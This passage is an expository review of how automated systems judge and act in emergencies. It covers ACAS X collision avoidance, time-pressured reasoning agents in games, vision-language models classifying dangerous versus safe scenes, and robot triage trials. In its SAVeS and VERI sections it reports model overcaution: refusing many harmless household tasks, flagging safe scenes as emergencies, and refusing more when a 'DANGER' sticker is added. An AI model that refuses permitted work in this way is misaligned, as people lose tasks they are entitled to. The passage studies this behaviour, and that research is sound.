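The values in the table are calculated as if the system will know the exact state from the next step onwards, so an action gets no credit for revealing information. This hardly matters in the air, where new measurements arrive every second whatever the pilot does. But a rescue robot that had to open a door to find out where the fire was would need a method that gives actions credit for the information they reveal.

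The calculation also produced behaviour that surprised many people who had worked for years on TCAS, the older system. When two aircraft are at nearly the same height with some time left, the best action can be to wait, which TCAS doesn't do. Drift will soon put one of them higher, and an instruction given too early might need reversing.

### Collision risk and alerts in simulation

Kochenderfer and colleagues measured safety with a risk ratio, the chance of a near mid-air collision with a system divided by the chance without one. For every 1,000 near collisions without a system, about 90 happened with TCAS and 48 with ACAS X. ACAS X therefore reduced the risk by about 46 per cent compared with TCAS, though the article gives 47 per cent in one sentence and 54 in another. It also issued 40 per cent fewer alerts. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer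 and Olson, 2013) reported that, after more tuning, both the collision risk and the alert rate were 59 per cent lower than with TCAS.

Reducing alerts matters because in some situations more than 80 per cent of TCAS's alerts come from normal flying with no risk of collision, so pilots experience the system as usually wrong. This figure differs from the false alarm rate, which is the share of safe encounters that set off an alert.

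The designers had tested and adjusted the system six times, using the same four collections of simulated and recorded encounters each time, so the 2012 results partly reflect how well they had fitted it to those encounters. EUROCONTROL's *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022) gives a more independent comparison. EUROCONTROL, which coordinates air traffic management in Europe, built its encounters from over 12 million flight hours of European radar data and simulated the equivalent of about 30 billion hours.

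When pilots followed their instructions, the airliner version of ACAS X was 16 to 24 per cent safer than the latest TCAS, and it issued about 60 per cent fewer instructions. The American studies had found a broadly similar reduction in alerts but a much larger safety gain. They used different traffic and different versions of ACAS X, so it's hard to say how much of that larger gain came from tuning.

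When one pilot didn't follow the instruction, the safety gain rose to about 47 per cent, probably because the designers had planned for such pilots. Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer explain in *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models* that an earlier version assumed pilots always responded to alerts in the same way, and that safety could suffer when they didn't. They gave the model a range of possible responses with a probability for each, so the calculation allowed for a pilot who ignores an instruction.

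In 2002, over Überlingen in Germany, the collision-avoidance system TCAS instructed the crew of one aircraft to climb. The crew followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend instead, and collided with an aircraft whose pilots were descending on TCAS's instructions. TCAS had no rule for this case and never reversed its advice to the second crew. Its designers later added one.

### Encounters outside the model

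In the 2012 tests, ACAS X was worse than TCAS in one kind of encounter, when aircraft land side by side on neighbouring runways. It issued 2,783 more alerts than TCAS in these encounters, an increase of over a third. Such landings are common and bring aircraft close together with little risk unless somebody makes a mistake. The designers hadn't modelled them, so ACAS X treated them like any other encounter.

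These extra alerts were a nuisance rather than a danger, but they show that a precomputed policy can prescribe an action in circumstances its designers left out without marking them as unfamiliar. The table gives a best action for any combination of the five variables, and two aircraft on parallel approaches can have the same five values as two about to collide. A fire commander who felt that something was odd could stop and look again.

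Designers can make up for some omissions by adjusting the scores in flight. Katz and colleagues describe penalties that discourage the system from ordering a descent when the aircraft is already low. The table also covers only one other aircraft at a time, so designers had to add a sensible rule for handling two. The system looks up each aircraft separately, takes the worse of the two scores for every action, and picks the action whose worse score is best.

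EUROCONTROL also found that TCAS did better in a few areas. Between 5,000 and 13,500 feet, TCAS was slightly more effective when both aircraft carried a collision avoidance system. ACAS X issued an instruction in only 85 per cent of very close encounters, compared with 97 per cent for TCAS. The missing instructions were all for aircraft converging very slowly, and their absence caused no harm in the simulations. It might still alarm pilots, so EUROCONTROL recommended that their training mention it. EUROCONTROL also recommended monitoring ACAS X in service, because the simulations were based on traffic from 2015 to 2018 and future traffic may differ.

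ACAS X came into use despite this. *NPA 2023-04* (2023), from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), records that the airliner version had become an international standard. EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025) covers it alongside TCAS as a system that meets the European requirement.

The method is much harder to apply to a fire. Even for encounters between aircraft, it limits how many variables can be used, as Corteguera (2020) points out in *Airborne collision avoidance with three-dimensional policy*. Five variables with 25 possible values each make just under 10 million states, and ten make about 95 trillion. A burning flat could easily need more than ten, to cover the temperature of each room, the doors, the smoke and the position of everyone inside. Engineers could still build tables for smaller problems within a fire, such as deciding when a robot should turn back as its own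 temperature rises.

### A world that doesn't wait

An agent that can't rely on a table has to think while the emergency develops. Most tests of language models pause until the model answers, so they don't measure the effect of thinking time. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) introduces Real-Time Reasoning Gym, a set of games that advance at a fixed rate. If the model hasn't chosen an action in time, the game applies a default one.

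The agent plays three games. In Freeway, it crosses several lanes of traffic and returns to the start if a car hits it. In Snake, it steers a growing snake towards food that soon disappears, while avoiding walls, obstacles and the snake's own body. In Overcooked, it makes soup with a partner who acts independently.

The researchers measured time in tokens, the words or parts of words that a language model produces, so that computer speed wouldn't affect the results. Scores range from 0 to 1, and each is an average over 32 runs per game. The reactive agent used DeepSeek-V3, a model that answers without long reasoning, and chose an action at every step. The planning agent used DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before producing a sequence of actions.

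With 8,000 tokens per step, the reactive agent scored 0.89 on the easy versions of the games but only 0.15 on the hard ones. In Snake, for example, it went for the nearest food and trapped itself three moves later. At medium difficulty, the planning agent scored 0.92 with plenty of time but 0.05 with little, because the position had changed by the time it finished planning.

| Tokens per step | Approximate time at DeepSeek's speed | Reactive | Planning | Both (AgileThinker) |
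|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 25 minutes | 0.39 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 16,000 | 13 minutes | 0.39 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| 8,000 | 6 minutes | 0.39 | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| 4,000 | 3 minutes | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.58 |

The planning agent was twice as good as the reactive agent with 16,000 tokens of time, but far worse with 8,000. Horvitz predicted this kind of crossover for a hypothetical intensive-care patient, and these measurements show one. The task was the same in both cases, so a designer could not have chosen the better agent by knowing only the kind of emergency.

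The planning agent's collapse is partly due to the default action. In Freeway and Snake, an agent that hasn't decided keeps moving in its last direction, so a snake that thinks for too long hits a wall. A robot that could stop safely while it thought would lose less, but waiting would still harm one standing in a corridor filling with smoke.

Simply cutting the reasoning short didn't work. When the researchers stopped DeepSeek-R1 at 4,000 tokens and required an action, it averaged about 0.01 on the medium games, usually because it hadn't reached a usable answer. Wu and colleagues had a milder form of this problem when they interrupted reasoning models.

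Wen and colleagues also had the planning model write a short program to choose every move, a rough equivalent of a precomputed policy. In Freeway, where few positions are possible, the program could search all the routes. It scored 0.94 at the slowest speed, almost as much as the planning agent. In Snake, one program looked only five moves ahead, and the method scored 0.21. In Overcooked, a program left the cook standing with an onion in hand because every pot was full, although finished soup was waiting to be served. As with ACAS X, working out the rule in advance worked where a few variables described the whole problem.

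### Reacting and planning at the same time

AgileThinker, the researchers' own agent, runs two models in parallel. The planning model reasons continuously about a position that may already be out of date. Near the end of each step, the reactive model reads the current position and whatever the planning model has written so far, then chooses one action. Its instructions are to treat the older reasoning as advice, which it may drop if the situation has changed.

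In one game of Snake, the planning model had found that going for the nearest food would trap the snake, but the snake moved on before the plan was complete. The reactive model used the unfinished reasoning and the snake's new position to turn towards safer food, which neither model would have managed alone. This arrangement makes long reasoning useful before it is complete, which is the main advantage of an interruptible algorithm.

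As the tasks got harder, AgileThinker's score fell from 0.88 to 0.50, while the reactive agent's fell to 0.15. As time got shorter, AgileThinker's score fell from 0.90 to 0.58, while the planning agent's fell to 0.05. AgileThinker did slightly worse than the better single method when the task was easy or time was plentiful, but this is a small disadvantage if the designer doesn't know what the agent will face.

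AgileThinker still needs a setting for how to divide each step's time between its reactive and planning models. The reactive model did badly with only 500 tokens, too few to process the planning model's advice and reason about it. With too many, it finished early and missed reasoning that the planning model produced afterwards. When each step allowed 8,000 tokens, the best share for the reactive model was about 5,000 in Freeway and 2,000 in the other games. AgileThinker beat the single-model agents over a wide range of settings, so a rough estimate of the best split would usually be enough.

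Wen and colleagues say AgileThinker consistently outperforms the other agents as difficulty and time pressure rise, but their results with a newer model, DeepSeek-V3.2, are less clear. On the hard games with 4,000 tokens per step, AgileThinker scored 0.45 in Freeway, 0.27 in Snake and 0.45 in Overcooked, while the reactive agent scored 0.47, 0.26 and 0.52. With so little time, the planning model may not produce enough useful advice to justify the time spent reading it. Running planning and reaction together is a good choice when time pressure is moderate, but reaction alone may be better when a problem is urgent enough.

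AgileThinker also uses two models, while the other agents use one. This is no disadvantage in these games, where each model has its own supply of tokens. On a robot with a single processor, the planning model could slow down the reactive one when a fast response matters most.

The researchers repeated the comparison using wall-clock time, and AgileThinker won all three games. But each step lasted six minutes. Even the fastest setting in the table allows about three minutes per action, and the hall in the flat fire would be impassable by then. A model that produced text a hundred times faster would cut this to about two seconds, so the result may well apply to real emergencies once the hardware is fast enough, but it doesn't show that these models could have helped in one.

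### Training against the clock

AgileThinker's designer fixes how much time goes to each kind of thinking. In *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026) instead trained one model to decide when to keep thinking and when to act. The model was Qwen3-4B, a small language model with 4 billion parameters. It learned by playing Snake and Frogger, a road-crossing game, and receiving a reward based on how well each game went.

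They made three changes to the usual training. First, the game kept moving while the model reasoned. Second, each new position went into the model's text as soon as it occurred, so a model halfway through planning a route could detect that a car was about to hit it. Third, the researchers gradually increased the time pressure. They started with 1,600 tokens between updates and shortened the interval every 40 training steps. If the final interval was to be 50 tokens, about 40 words, each cut shortened it by about a fifth.

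They added the changes one at a time, which shows how much each contributed. These are the rewards in Snake with 50 tokens between updates, where 1 is a perfect score:

| Training | Tasks used in training | Unfamiliar task |
|---|---|---|
| Game waits for the model | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Game keeps moving | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| New positions arrive during reasoning | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Time pressure rises gradually | 0.85 | 0.60 |

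Most of the improvement came from letting the game move during training. Gradual pressure helped a lot on the trained tasks but added only 0.03 on the unfamiliar one. Showing new positions during reasoning was more useful when there was more time to reason. With 200 tokens between updates, it raised the reward on trained tasks from 0.56 to 0.94. The models Wu and colleagues tested often did worse when new information arrived late in their reasoning, but this gain suggests that training can prevent much of that.

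The researchers also counted how each game of Frogger ended on a task the agents hadn't practised, again with 50 tokens between updates:

| Training | Won | Lost while still thinking | Lost through a bad move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game waits for the model | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Reasoning cut off before each update | 24% | 0% | 76% |
| All three changes | 69% | 19% | 12% |

The first agent never made a bad move but lost every game, so an engineer who measured only the quality of decisions would have chosen it over the others. The second agent always acted in time but usually chose the wrong action. The agent with all three changes sometimes acted too late and sometimes chose wrongly, but it made far fewer mistakes in total.

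With 400 tokens between updates, cutting off the reasoning won slightly more games, 97 per cent against 95. Training an agent to judge its own time therefore helped only when there was too little time to think everything through. Schneider and colleagues conclude that their agent learned to use its reasoning where it was most useful. The pattern of errors is indirect evidence for this. A more direct test would compare how long the agent thought when a car was close and when the road was clear.

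A reactive agent, trained to act without reasoning, did no better than the reasoning agents trained under time pressure, even at the fastest speed. On the tasks used in training, the agent with all three changes beat the reactive agent by an average of 33 per cent. On unfamiliar tasks, the reactive agent's reward fell by 28 per cent, while no reasoning agent's reward fell by more than 10 per cent.

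This seems to conflict with the worked example in which recognition beats deliberation when a fire is fast enough, but deliberation in that example always took 60 seconds. An agent that can think for a moment and then act shouldn't do much worse than one that can't think at all, provided it has learned when to stop. The same conclusion follows in theory from the value of computation, and the trained agent is some evidence that a machine can learn roughly when to stop without calculating that value.

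AgileThinker did badly in this comparison, with an average reward of 18 per cent on unfamiliar tasks. It ran on a 4-billion-parameter model trained on games that paused until the model acted, whereas Wen and colleagues had used much larger models. The result shows that, for this small model, training under time pressure worked better than adding a second thread, but it doesn't show which would work better for a large one. A designer could also combine the two by training both threads under time pressure.

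### From Snake to a rescue

Games are useful for identifying causes. Schneider and colleagues could change one part of the training and measure the effect over 2,048 test games with each agent, which nobody could do with burning buildings. The failure was almost total and the remedy was simple, so the results strongly suggest that an agent trained in an environment that waits for it to act will be badly prepared for one that doesn't.

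Both sets of games are a much weaker test of situation assessment, because the agent gets the positions of everything that matters as text, with no smoke or faulty sensors. In Freeway, the instructions even include the formula for where each car will be at any later time. Of Endsley's three levels, perception and comprehension are largely done for the agent, which leaves projection and the choice of action, so an agent could play Frogger perfectly and still be unable to tell a house fire from a false alarm.

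The unfamiliar tasks were also only mildly unfamiliar. In Snake, the agent had to eat numbered food in order, and in Frogger it had to cross the road and come back. The board, the cars and the consequences of hitting something were the same as before, and the agent was told the new goal. The captain in Klein's story faced a less familiar situation that was harder to recognise, because the basement fire looked like a back-room fire and nobody told him it was different.

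Success in the games is also defined in advance. An apple is worth a fixed amount, and a frog's death loses only that game. A rescue robot may have to choose between a likely rescue of one person and a less likely rescue of two, and more training on Snake won't teach it how to make that choice.

Mistakes in a simulator do little harm, so an agent can learn by making them. The model played well over 100,000 games in training, and at the start about 40 per cent of its Frogger games ended in a bad move. Schneider and colleagues also point out a difficulty with increasing the pressure gradually, as their training does: the trainer must control how fast the world changes. A trainer can't slow down a real fire for a beginner, so this part of the training would have to happen in a simulator.

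Counting time in tokens leaves out a robot's other delays. At the speed Wen and colleagues measured, 50 tokens take a little over two seconds, which would be fast enough for many emergencies. But a robot also has to process its camera images, turn a decision into movement, and carry out the movement. If the robot takes four seconds to open a door, an agent that has learned to decide at the last possible moment will be four seconds late. A useful trial on a physical robot would measure the time from when the danger first becomes visible until the person is safe.

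## Tests of whether AI systems can tell an emergency from a safe scene

Unlike the agents that played Snake and Frogger, a rescue robot has to work from camera images and judge whether anything is wrong before it can choose a route. People sometimes misjudge this. In October 2023, fire crews in New York and Seoul responded to apparent fires that were actually fireplace videos playing on high-definition screens.

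Choi, Lee and Song (2025), in *Better Safe Than Sorry?*, tested whether vision-language models, which answer questions about images, make the same kind of mistake. Their test, VERI, has 100 pairs of AI-generated images, each matching an emergency with a similar-looking safe scene, such as a person who needs CPR and someone practising CPR on a mannequin. Three people checked every image and had it revised until they all agreed on it. The researchers asked 17 models whether each scene was dangerous or safe.

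The models identified 70 to 100 per cent of the emergencies but classified 31 to 96 per cent of the safe scenes as dangerous. All 17 models misjudged seven of the safe scenes, including a thunderstorm on a drive-in cinema screen and a flood on a poster. In most of those seven, the models misread what was in the picture. Over the whole test, however, in 88 to 98 per cent of errors the model identified the objects correctly but exaggerated the risk, which in Endsley's terms is a failure of comprehension rather than perception. For example, one answer described a child's shirt as a possible choking hazard.

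### Checking the false alarm rates

The paper gives two measures for each model. Recall is the share of emergencies that the model caught, and precision is the share of its alarms that were real. Together they determine the false alarm rate. GPT-4o had a recall of 0.98, so it raised correct alarms on 98 of the 100 emergencies. Its precision was 0.645, so those 98 were 64.5 per cent of all its alarms. It therefore raised 152 alarms in total, 54 of them on safe scenes. The text of the paper gives the false alarm rate as 38 per cent.

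| Model | Emergencies caught | Alarms that were real | False alarm rate implied by these figures | False alarm rate given in the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98% | 64.5% | 54% | 38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% | 64.0% | 55% | 39% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 91% | 58.0% | 66% | 42% |

For Claude, 42 per cent is exactly the share of alarms that were false, so Choi and colleagues may have confused two quantities, although the other two figures don't quite fit that explanation. The overall range of 31 to 96 per cent agrees with the precision and recall figures, so the higher rates are probably correct.

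The researchers also tested four of the models on 25 pairs of real photographs. GPT-4o's results imply false alarms on 11 of the 25 safe photographs, and Claude's imply 19. The sample is tiny and includes only one medical pair, but it suggests that the problem isn't limited to generated images.

Larger models did not consistently raise fewer false alarms. In the Qwen2.5-VL family, the implied false alarm rate fell from 96 per cent for the smallest model to 48 per cent for the largest. In the InternVL3 family, the middle-sized model had the lowest rate, at 31 per cent, and the largest was at 50 per cent.

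### When emergencies are rare

Half of the images in VERI show emergencies. A camera in a home or a street sees very few, and this changes what an alarm means. Let *p* be the share of scenes that are emergencies, *r* the share of emergencies that the system catches, and *f* its false alarm rate. The share of alarms that are real is

p × r / ( p × r + (1 − p) × f )

If one scene in 1,000 is an emergency, a system that performs as GPT-4o did would catch 980 of the 1,000 emergencies in a million scenes. It would also raise about 540,000 false alarms, so only about one in 550 of its alarms would be real.

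| False alarm rate | Share of alarms that are real, if 1 scene in 1,000 is an emergency |
|---|---|
| 54% | 0.2% |
| 38% | 0.3% |
| 10% | 1% |
| 1% | 9% |
| 0.1% | 50% |

The disagreement between the 38 and 54 per cent figures hardly matters here, because either false-alarm rate would make the system useless for calling fire engines automatically. Even a system that wrongly flagged only one safe scene in 100 would raise ten false alarms for every correct one.

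The calculation probably overstates how often the models would raise false alarms in a home, because Choi and colleagues chose safe scenes that look like emergencies. A living room camera mostly records ordinary scenes, such as an empty sofa. The false alarm rate on those scenes should be much lower than 54 per cent, but VERI doesn't measure it. The last row of the table shows how low it has to be.

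How much a false alarm matters depends on what the system does next. Choi and colleagues estimate that a false call-out costs $1,000 to $2,500. At 550 alarms per real emergency, a city would spend about $550,000 to $1.4 million on call-outs for each emergency it found, and would soon run out of crews. A robot that responded to its first alarm by moving closer and looking again would lose a few seconds, which most emergencies allow. A high false alarm rate is therefore tolerable in a system whose first action is quick and reversible.

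### Trading false alarms for missed emergencies

To reduce false alarms, the researchers gave four models a stricter instruction to answer "dangerous" only for a clear and immediate risk that required action. False alarms fell, but the models missed more emergencies.

They also varied how high a model's estimated probability of danger had to be to count as an alarm. At the best setting for InternVL3-8B, the model caught 63 per cent of emergencies, and 78 per cent of its alarms were real. With 100 images of each kind, those figures imply about 18 false alarms and 37 missed emergencies, so misses now outnumbered false alarms, although Choi and colleagues conclude that false alarms still dominated.

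This suggests that overreaction depends partly on where the designer sets the threshold. But changing the threshold cannot make a model better at telling the two kinds of scene apart. Given one emergency and one safe scene picked at random, InternVL3-8B would rate the emergency as more dangerous only about 72 per cent of the time. The largest Qwen model did no better than chance on this measure, although its answers in words were clearly better than chance. The probabilities taken from a model may therefore be a poor basis for setting a threshold.

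### Danger and oddity

Newer models have replaced all of these. In *Hazard or Anomaly?*, Indukuri, Eskandari and colleagues (2026) tested some more recent ones. They suspected that models overreact because they confuse danger with oddness. An armchair in a bathroom is odd but harmless, while a running saw on a workbench is dangerous but in its usual place. Their 610 generated images include scenes that are odd, dangerous, both or neither, and the models had to judge the two properties separately.

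The researchers tested three prompts. The first gave plain instructions, and the second added four worked examples. The third told the model to look for anything that could cause harm, then for anything odd, and then to decide. Half of the images were dangerous and half were safe. The false alarm rates below are derived from that even split and the reported precision and recall.

| Model | Dangers caught, step by step | False alarm rate, step by step | Dangers caught, with examples | False alarm rate, with examples |
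|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96% | 36% | 88% | 19% |
| GPT-4.1 | 97% | 40% | 90% | 23% |
| Mistral Large | 97% | 50% | 80% | 23% |
| Ministral 14B | 99% | 66% | 83% | 28% |
| Ministral 3B | 98% | 63% | 79% | 26% |

Every model raised more false alarms and missed fewer dangers when it worked step by step than when it worked from examples. The wording of the step-by-step prompt may explain this better than the reasoning itself, because the prompt began by telling the model to search for possible harm, which would tend to make it report more. A fairer comparison would include a step-by-step prompt that began by telling the model to look for reasons to think the scene was safe.

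The false alarm rates are lower than GPT-4o's on VERI, but the images are different, and not all of them are safe scenes designed to look dangerous. If one scene in 1,000 were an emergency, about 0.5 per cent of alarms would be real even at Gemini 3 Flash's false alarm rate of 19 per cent.

Indukuri and colleagues then ran their prompts on the VERI images. Plain instructions that separated danger from oddity produced significantly more accurate answers than the original VERI question. The worked examples did poorly, although they had given the best results on danger in the researchers' own images. A fire service that chose a prompt by its score on one set of images could easily choose the wrong prompt. The labels are also somewhat unreliable, because a few people without safety training assigned them and left out the images they couldn't agree on.

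An agent that relies on recognition benefits from distinguishing the unusual from the dangerous. The captain in Klein's story was right to act on a strangely quiet fire, because the quietness didn't match what he expected. But a model that treats everything unusual as dangerous would also clear the building when it saw a guest in a red costume, so it should respond to something unusual by looking again before it sounds an alarm.

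### The same instruction in two kitchens

*SAVeS* (Hinojosa, Grange and Ghanem, 2026) tests whether models can judge from an image if a robot should follow an instruction. The benchmark has 60 household instructions, each paired with one image in which following it is safe and one in which it is unsafe. For example, putting the items on the counter into a glass jar is fine if they are sweets, but dangerous if they are detergent capsules and the jar's label says it is for children. The researchers prompted the models to check for a safety risk before giving a plan. They also used 67 pairs of images from an older benchmark, MSSBench, which consists mainly of simulated scenes.

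| Model | SAVeS: refused unsafe task | SAVeS: refused safe task | MSSBench: refused unsafe task | MSSBench: refused safe task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98% | 50% | 55% | 10% |
| GPT-5-mini | 97% | 60% | 49% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 98% | 57% | 58% | 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75% | 25% | 27% | 21% |

On SAVeS, the two best models caught nearly every hazard but refused about half of the harmless tasks, much like GPT-4o on VERI a year earlier. On MSSBench, the same two models refused far fewer safe tasks but missed more than 40 per cent of the hazards. A model's false alarm rate depends on the pictures, so a builder can't look up a single figure for it. A robot that seems overcautious in one building may miss hazards in another.

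Models have clearly become better at refusing for the right reason. GPT-5 refused the task in 98 per cent of the unsafe SAVeS scenes and named the actual hazard each time. LLaVA-HF-13B, an older open model, refused 92 per cent of unsafe tasks in one test but named the hazard in only 13 per cent. It also refused 93 per cent of safe tasks. GPT-5 judged all these answers, including its own.

The researchers also added marks to the images without changing the scene. On MSSBench, Qwen3-VL-8B refused 73 per cent of unsafe tasks when red circles marked the important objects, but 42 per cent when the circles were white. Red circles also raised its refusals of safe tasks, from 15 to 39 per cent. On SAVeS, a sticker reading "DANGER" raised the larger Qwen3-VL-32B's refusals of safe tasks from 23 to 92 per cent.

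Taking danger signs seriously is sensible, but the colour of a circle is no evidence of whether a microwave with a knife in it is dangerous. Fire scenes are full of red signs, red extinguishers and warning tape, most of which were there before the fire. A model that relies on such cues may be right for a bad reason in training and wrong when the cues don't match the actual danger. Kahneman and Klein's first condition for trusting recognition was that the cues reliably predict what matters.

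Showing the model a close-up as well as the whole image helped more. On MSSBench, Qwen3-VL-32B named the right hazard in 46 per cent of unsafe scenes, up from 6 per cent, while its refusals of safe tasks rose only from 16 to 18 per cent. But the researchers supplied the close-ups. A robot would have to work out for itself where to look, which is much of the skill fire officers described in their interviews.

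### Smoke, shaking cameras and things out of view

Most of these images are sharp, well lit and still. For *EgoSafe*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) staged 250 short incidents, mostly thefts and fights, and filmed them with a phone from the point of view of someone at the scene. They then made 11 altered copies of each video, some darker, some blurred and some shaky, for a total of 3,000 clips. Each clip has four questions about what was there at the start, what blocked the view, what happened while it was blocked, and how the incident ended.

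In one clip, a stranger drops a water bottle and bends down to apologise, hiding the victim's open bag while an accomplice takes the wallet from it. Qwen3-VL described the scene well but reported that the wallet was still in the bag. Fires present the same problem. In the laundry-chute case, the fire officer had to infer what had happened where he couldn't see.

GPT-5 scored 74.6 out of 100 for reasoning, and the best open model, InternVL 3.5, scored 52.9. Human volunteers scored 89.9, but they chose from a list of answers, while the models wrote their answers and GPT-5 graded them, again including its own. The real gap between GPT-5 and people could therefore be smaller or larger than 15 points.

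The reasoning scores of five small open models fell by an average of 24 to 44 per cent on the altered clips. Chen and colleagues attribute this to noise, but one of their alterations mirrors the picture, which removes no information. Mirroring lowered InternVL 3.5's score from 68 to 53, close to its average of 52 over all the alterations. The researchers also wrote new questions for each copy, and those for the altered clips may have been harder. Smaller models may well do worse in bad conditions, but this experiment doesn't show how much of the fall comes from darkness or shaking.

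The same study measured overconfidence as the average gap between confidence and accuracy. The gap was 28.5 percentage points for GPT-5, 19.9 for people and between 48 and 92 for the open models. The exact sizes are doubtful, because a gap of 92 points would mean that MiniCPM-V 4.5 was almost always certain and right no more than 8 per cent of the time, which is hard to reconcile with its better scores on the other measures. Still, all five open models showed large gaps. This matters in an emergency because a robot that is certain about what happened behind smoke has no reason to go and check.

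Yara (2026), in *HorusEye*, added computer-generated fog and smoke to 3,811 photographs and asked models to draw a box around a particular person. The score is the area shared by the drawn box and the correct box, divided by the total area they cover. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 0.64 on clear pictures and 0.57 in either fog or smoke. That is a modest loss, but the smoke was only moderately thick, and smoke in a burning hall can hide a person completely. The model is also old.

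A third version of the photographs used greyscale copies to imitate a thermal camera, and Gemini's score on it fell to 0.40. A real thermal camera shows heat and can pick out a body through smoke, so this score is little evidence of how Gemini would perform with one. The score may have fallen partly because descriptions such as "the man in the red shirt" relied on colour.

Gemini improved by 47 per cent on the greyscale pictures it had first got wrong, after two rounds of advice such as "look more to the left". The advice came from someone who knew the correct answer, which nobody would at a real fire. Posture matters because a person lying down may need help sooner. Gemini correctly identified whether someone in a greyscale picture was standing, sitting or lying 94 per cent of the time from the whole image, but only 68 per cent from a close-up alone. As in SAVeS, it seems safest to use a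 close-up alongside the whole image.

### What robot control models do when something goes wrong

Vision-language-action models turn a camera image and an instruction directly into robot movements. In *Beyond Behaviour* (October 2026), Vo and Phung examined three of them: VLA-JEPA, GR00T N1.7 and X-VLA. They used 1,506 generated videos in which a household robot causes harm, for instance by dropping a mug, starting a kitchen fire or stabbing someone. The models received one frame at a time, always with the instruction "complete the household task".

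The first part of the study looked for a reaction inside the models. Each model represents a frame as a long list of numbers, and the researchers measured how those numbers changed from one frame to the next. They compared each change with the changes during calm frames, before any harm was visible. In slightly simplified form, their measure of surprise is

Q = √( Σⱼ (δⱼ − μⱼ)² / σⱼ² )

Here δⱼ is the rate at which the *j*-th number is changing, and μⱼ and σⱼ are the average and spread of that rate in calm frames. A large Q means the model's internal state is changing in an unusual way.

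Surprise rose as the harm approached and peaked when the harm became visible. The rise was clear in the parts of the models that process images and language, but weaker in the part that produces movements. At first sight, the models seem to detect danger but fail to pass that information to the movement part.

But frames near the moment of harm also differ from calm frames because they come later in the video, and generated videos drift away from their starting image over time. The researchers therefore compared each frame only with calm frames from the same second of other videos. The rise before the harm then disappeared in one of the two video collections, leaving only the peak at impact, but it remained in the other, which supplied 1,200 of the videos.

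Harm also involves sudden movement, and a falling mug changes the image whether or not it breaks. To account for this, Vo and Phung measured how fast objects moved, after subtracting camera movement. They also measured changes that movement can't explain, such as a spreading spill or a flash of flame. When they compared only frames with similar amounts of both, the difference in surprise shrank to about a third of its original size, so most of the apparent sensitivity to danger was sensitivity to change. GR00T N1.7 was a partial exception, because its language layers stayed unusually active after the harm even when the researchers also matched the time and the type of danger.

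The second part tested each model's first movement. The researchers estimated where the robot's gripper and the danger were in the picture, rebuilt that layout in a simulator and recorded whether the gripper moved towards the danger or away from it. In most settings, the gripper moved towards the danger. Only X-VLA, in the smaller collection, showed no clear tendency either way.

This result is hard to interpret because the study has no comparison with calm frames. A robot arm normally reaches for the thing it is working on, and in these videos the harm usually happens there, so the models may have moved towards the mug in the same way before it fell. The experiment gives no sign that danger makes them pull back, but it doesn't show that danger makes them move closer or that they ignore it. Running the same test on the calm frames would settle much of this.

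Moving away isn't always right, either. A robot should pull its knife away from a person's hand, but it should move towards a pan fire if it is holding the lid. The instruction gave the models a reason only to carry on with the task, and they did not see earlier frames or the view from the robot's wrist. A vehicle can do serious harm by continuing an ordinary manoeuvre after a crash, as a Cruise robotaxi did in 2023, so a better test would score whether the movement improved or worsened the outcome.

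### Robots that look for casualties

DARPA, the American military research agency, has tested whole robots in its Triage Challenge, named for the sorting of casualties by how urgently they need treatment. The final simulated a tornado that had just hit an open-air market and left 54 casualties. According to *DARPA Triage Challenge, vince RoboScout con droni e robot Spot* (Violante, 2026), some were trapped in collapsed buildings and basements, some had slumped in cars, and others lay on the ground or wandered about asking for help. RoboScout, a team from the University of Maryland, won $1.5 million using its own drones and three four-legged Spot robots.

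RoboScout finished third in the first year and second in the next, when the scenarios were a daytime air crash and a nighttime attack on a convoy. The University of Maryland reports that RoboScout also won the second year's award for finding the most casualties. eWeek's *Inside DARPA's High-Stakes Challenge to Build Life-Saving Robots* names DART, a team led by the Battelle Memorial Institute, as the second-year winner.

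This is a much more realistic test of assessment than a set of still images, because the robots have to choose where to look and find people before they can assess them. But a first prize reflects only how a team did against its rivals, not how many casualties it missed or how often it misjudged an injury. In an account from the University of Maryland, RoboScout engineer Josh Gaus says that robots miss people who are half buried, hidden by foliage or missing a limb if their training data contained nothing similar. Those are often the people who most need to be found. He recommends using drones for what they do well, such as surveying the whole scene, and leaving unusual cases to people.

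A separate competition used records of real injuries. ExecutiveGov reports that teams had to predict which patients would need a life-saving intervention. That is a better question than whether a scene is dangerous, because a medic can use the answer to decide what to do.

### Whether better recognition leads to better action

VERI also tested whether models could say what to do about each emergency they had recognised. GPT-4o scored the advice from 0 to 1 against answers that people had checked. InternVL3-8B, which had the lowest false alarm rate, scored 0.61. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a false alarm rate of about 55 per cent but gave the best advice, at 0.77. Advice also improved with model size more consistently than recognition did. These results suggest that recognising emergencies and giving advice about them are fairly separate abilities, so a builder can't assume that improving one will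 improve the other.

A model can also recognize that a scene is dangerous but misidentify the danger. One model, shown a small girl beside a hot kettle, suggested checking that the kettle was plugged in. Another, shown surfers in a lightning storm, advised warning them about a big wave. Both had passed the first test by answering "dangerous". An agent that acted on either suggestion would have done no better than one that missed the emergency, and with the kettle it might have done worse.

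Emergency calls allow a more direct test, since software can raise an alert and a trained person can act on it immediately. In Copenhagen, Stig Blomberg and colleagues (2021) ran a trial of software that listened to calls and flagged probable cardiac arrests, and they randomised whether the dispatcher saw each flag. The software alone caught more arrests than dispatchers without its help, but raised many more false alarms. Dispatchers who saw the flags did not recognise significantly more arrests than those who didn't.

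Because the trial randomised who saw a flag, differences between dispatchers or callers are unlikely to explain the result, though the trial could have missed a small benefit. A good detector might add so little for at least two plausible reasons. Dispatchers may have already recognised the arrest when the flag appears, which calls for faster alerts, or they may discount flags from a system that is usually wrong, which calls for fewer false alerts. Software that caught a larger share of arrests would not solve either problem.

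## Accident investigations of automated systems that misread an emergency

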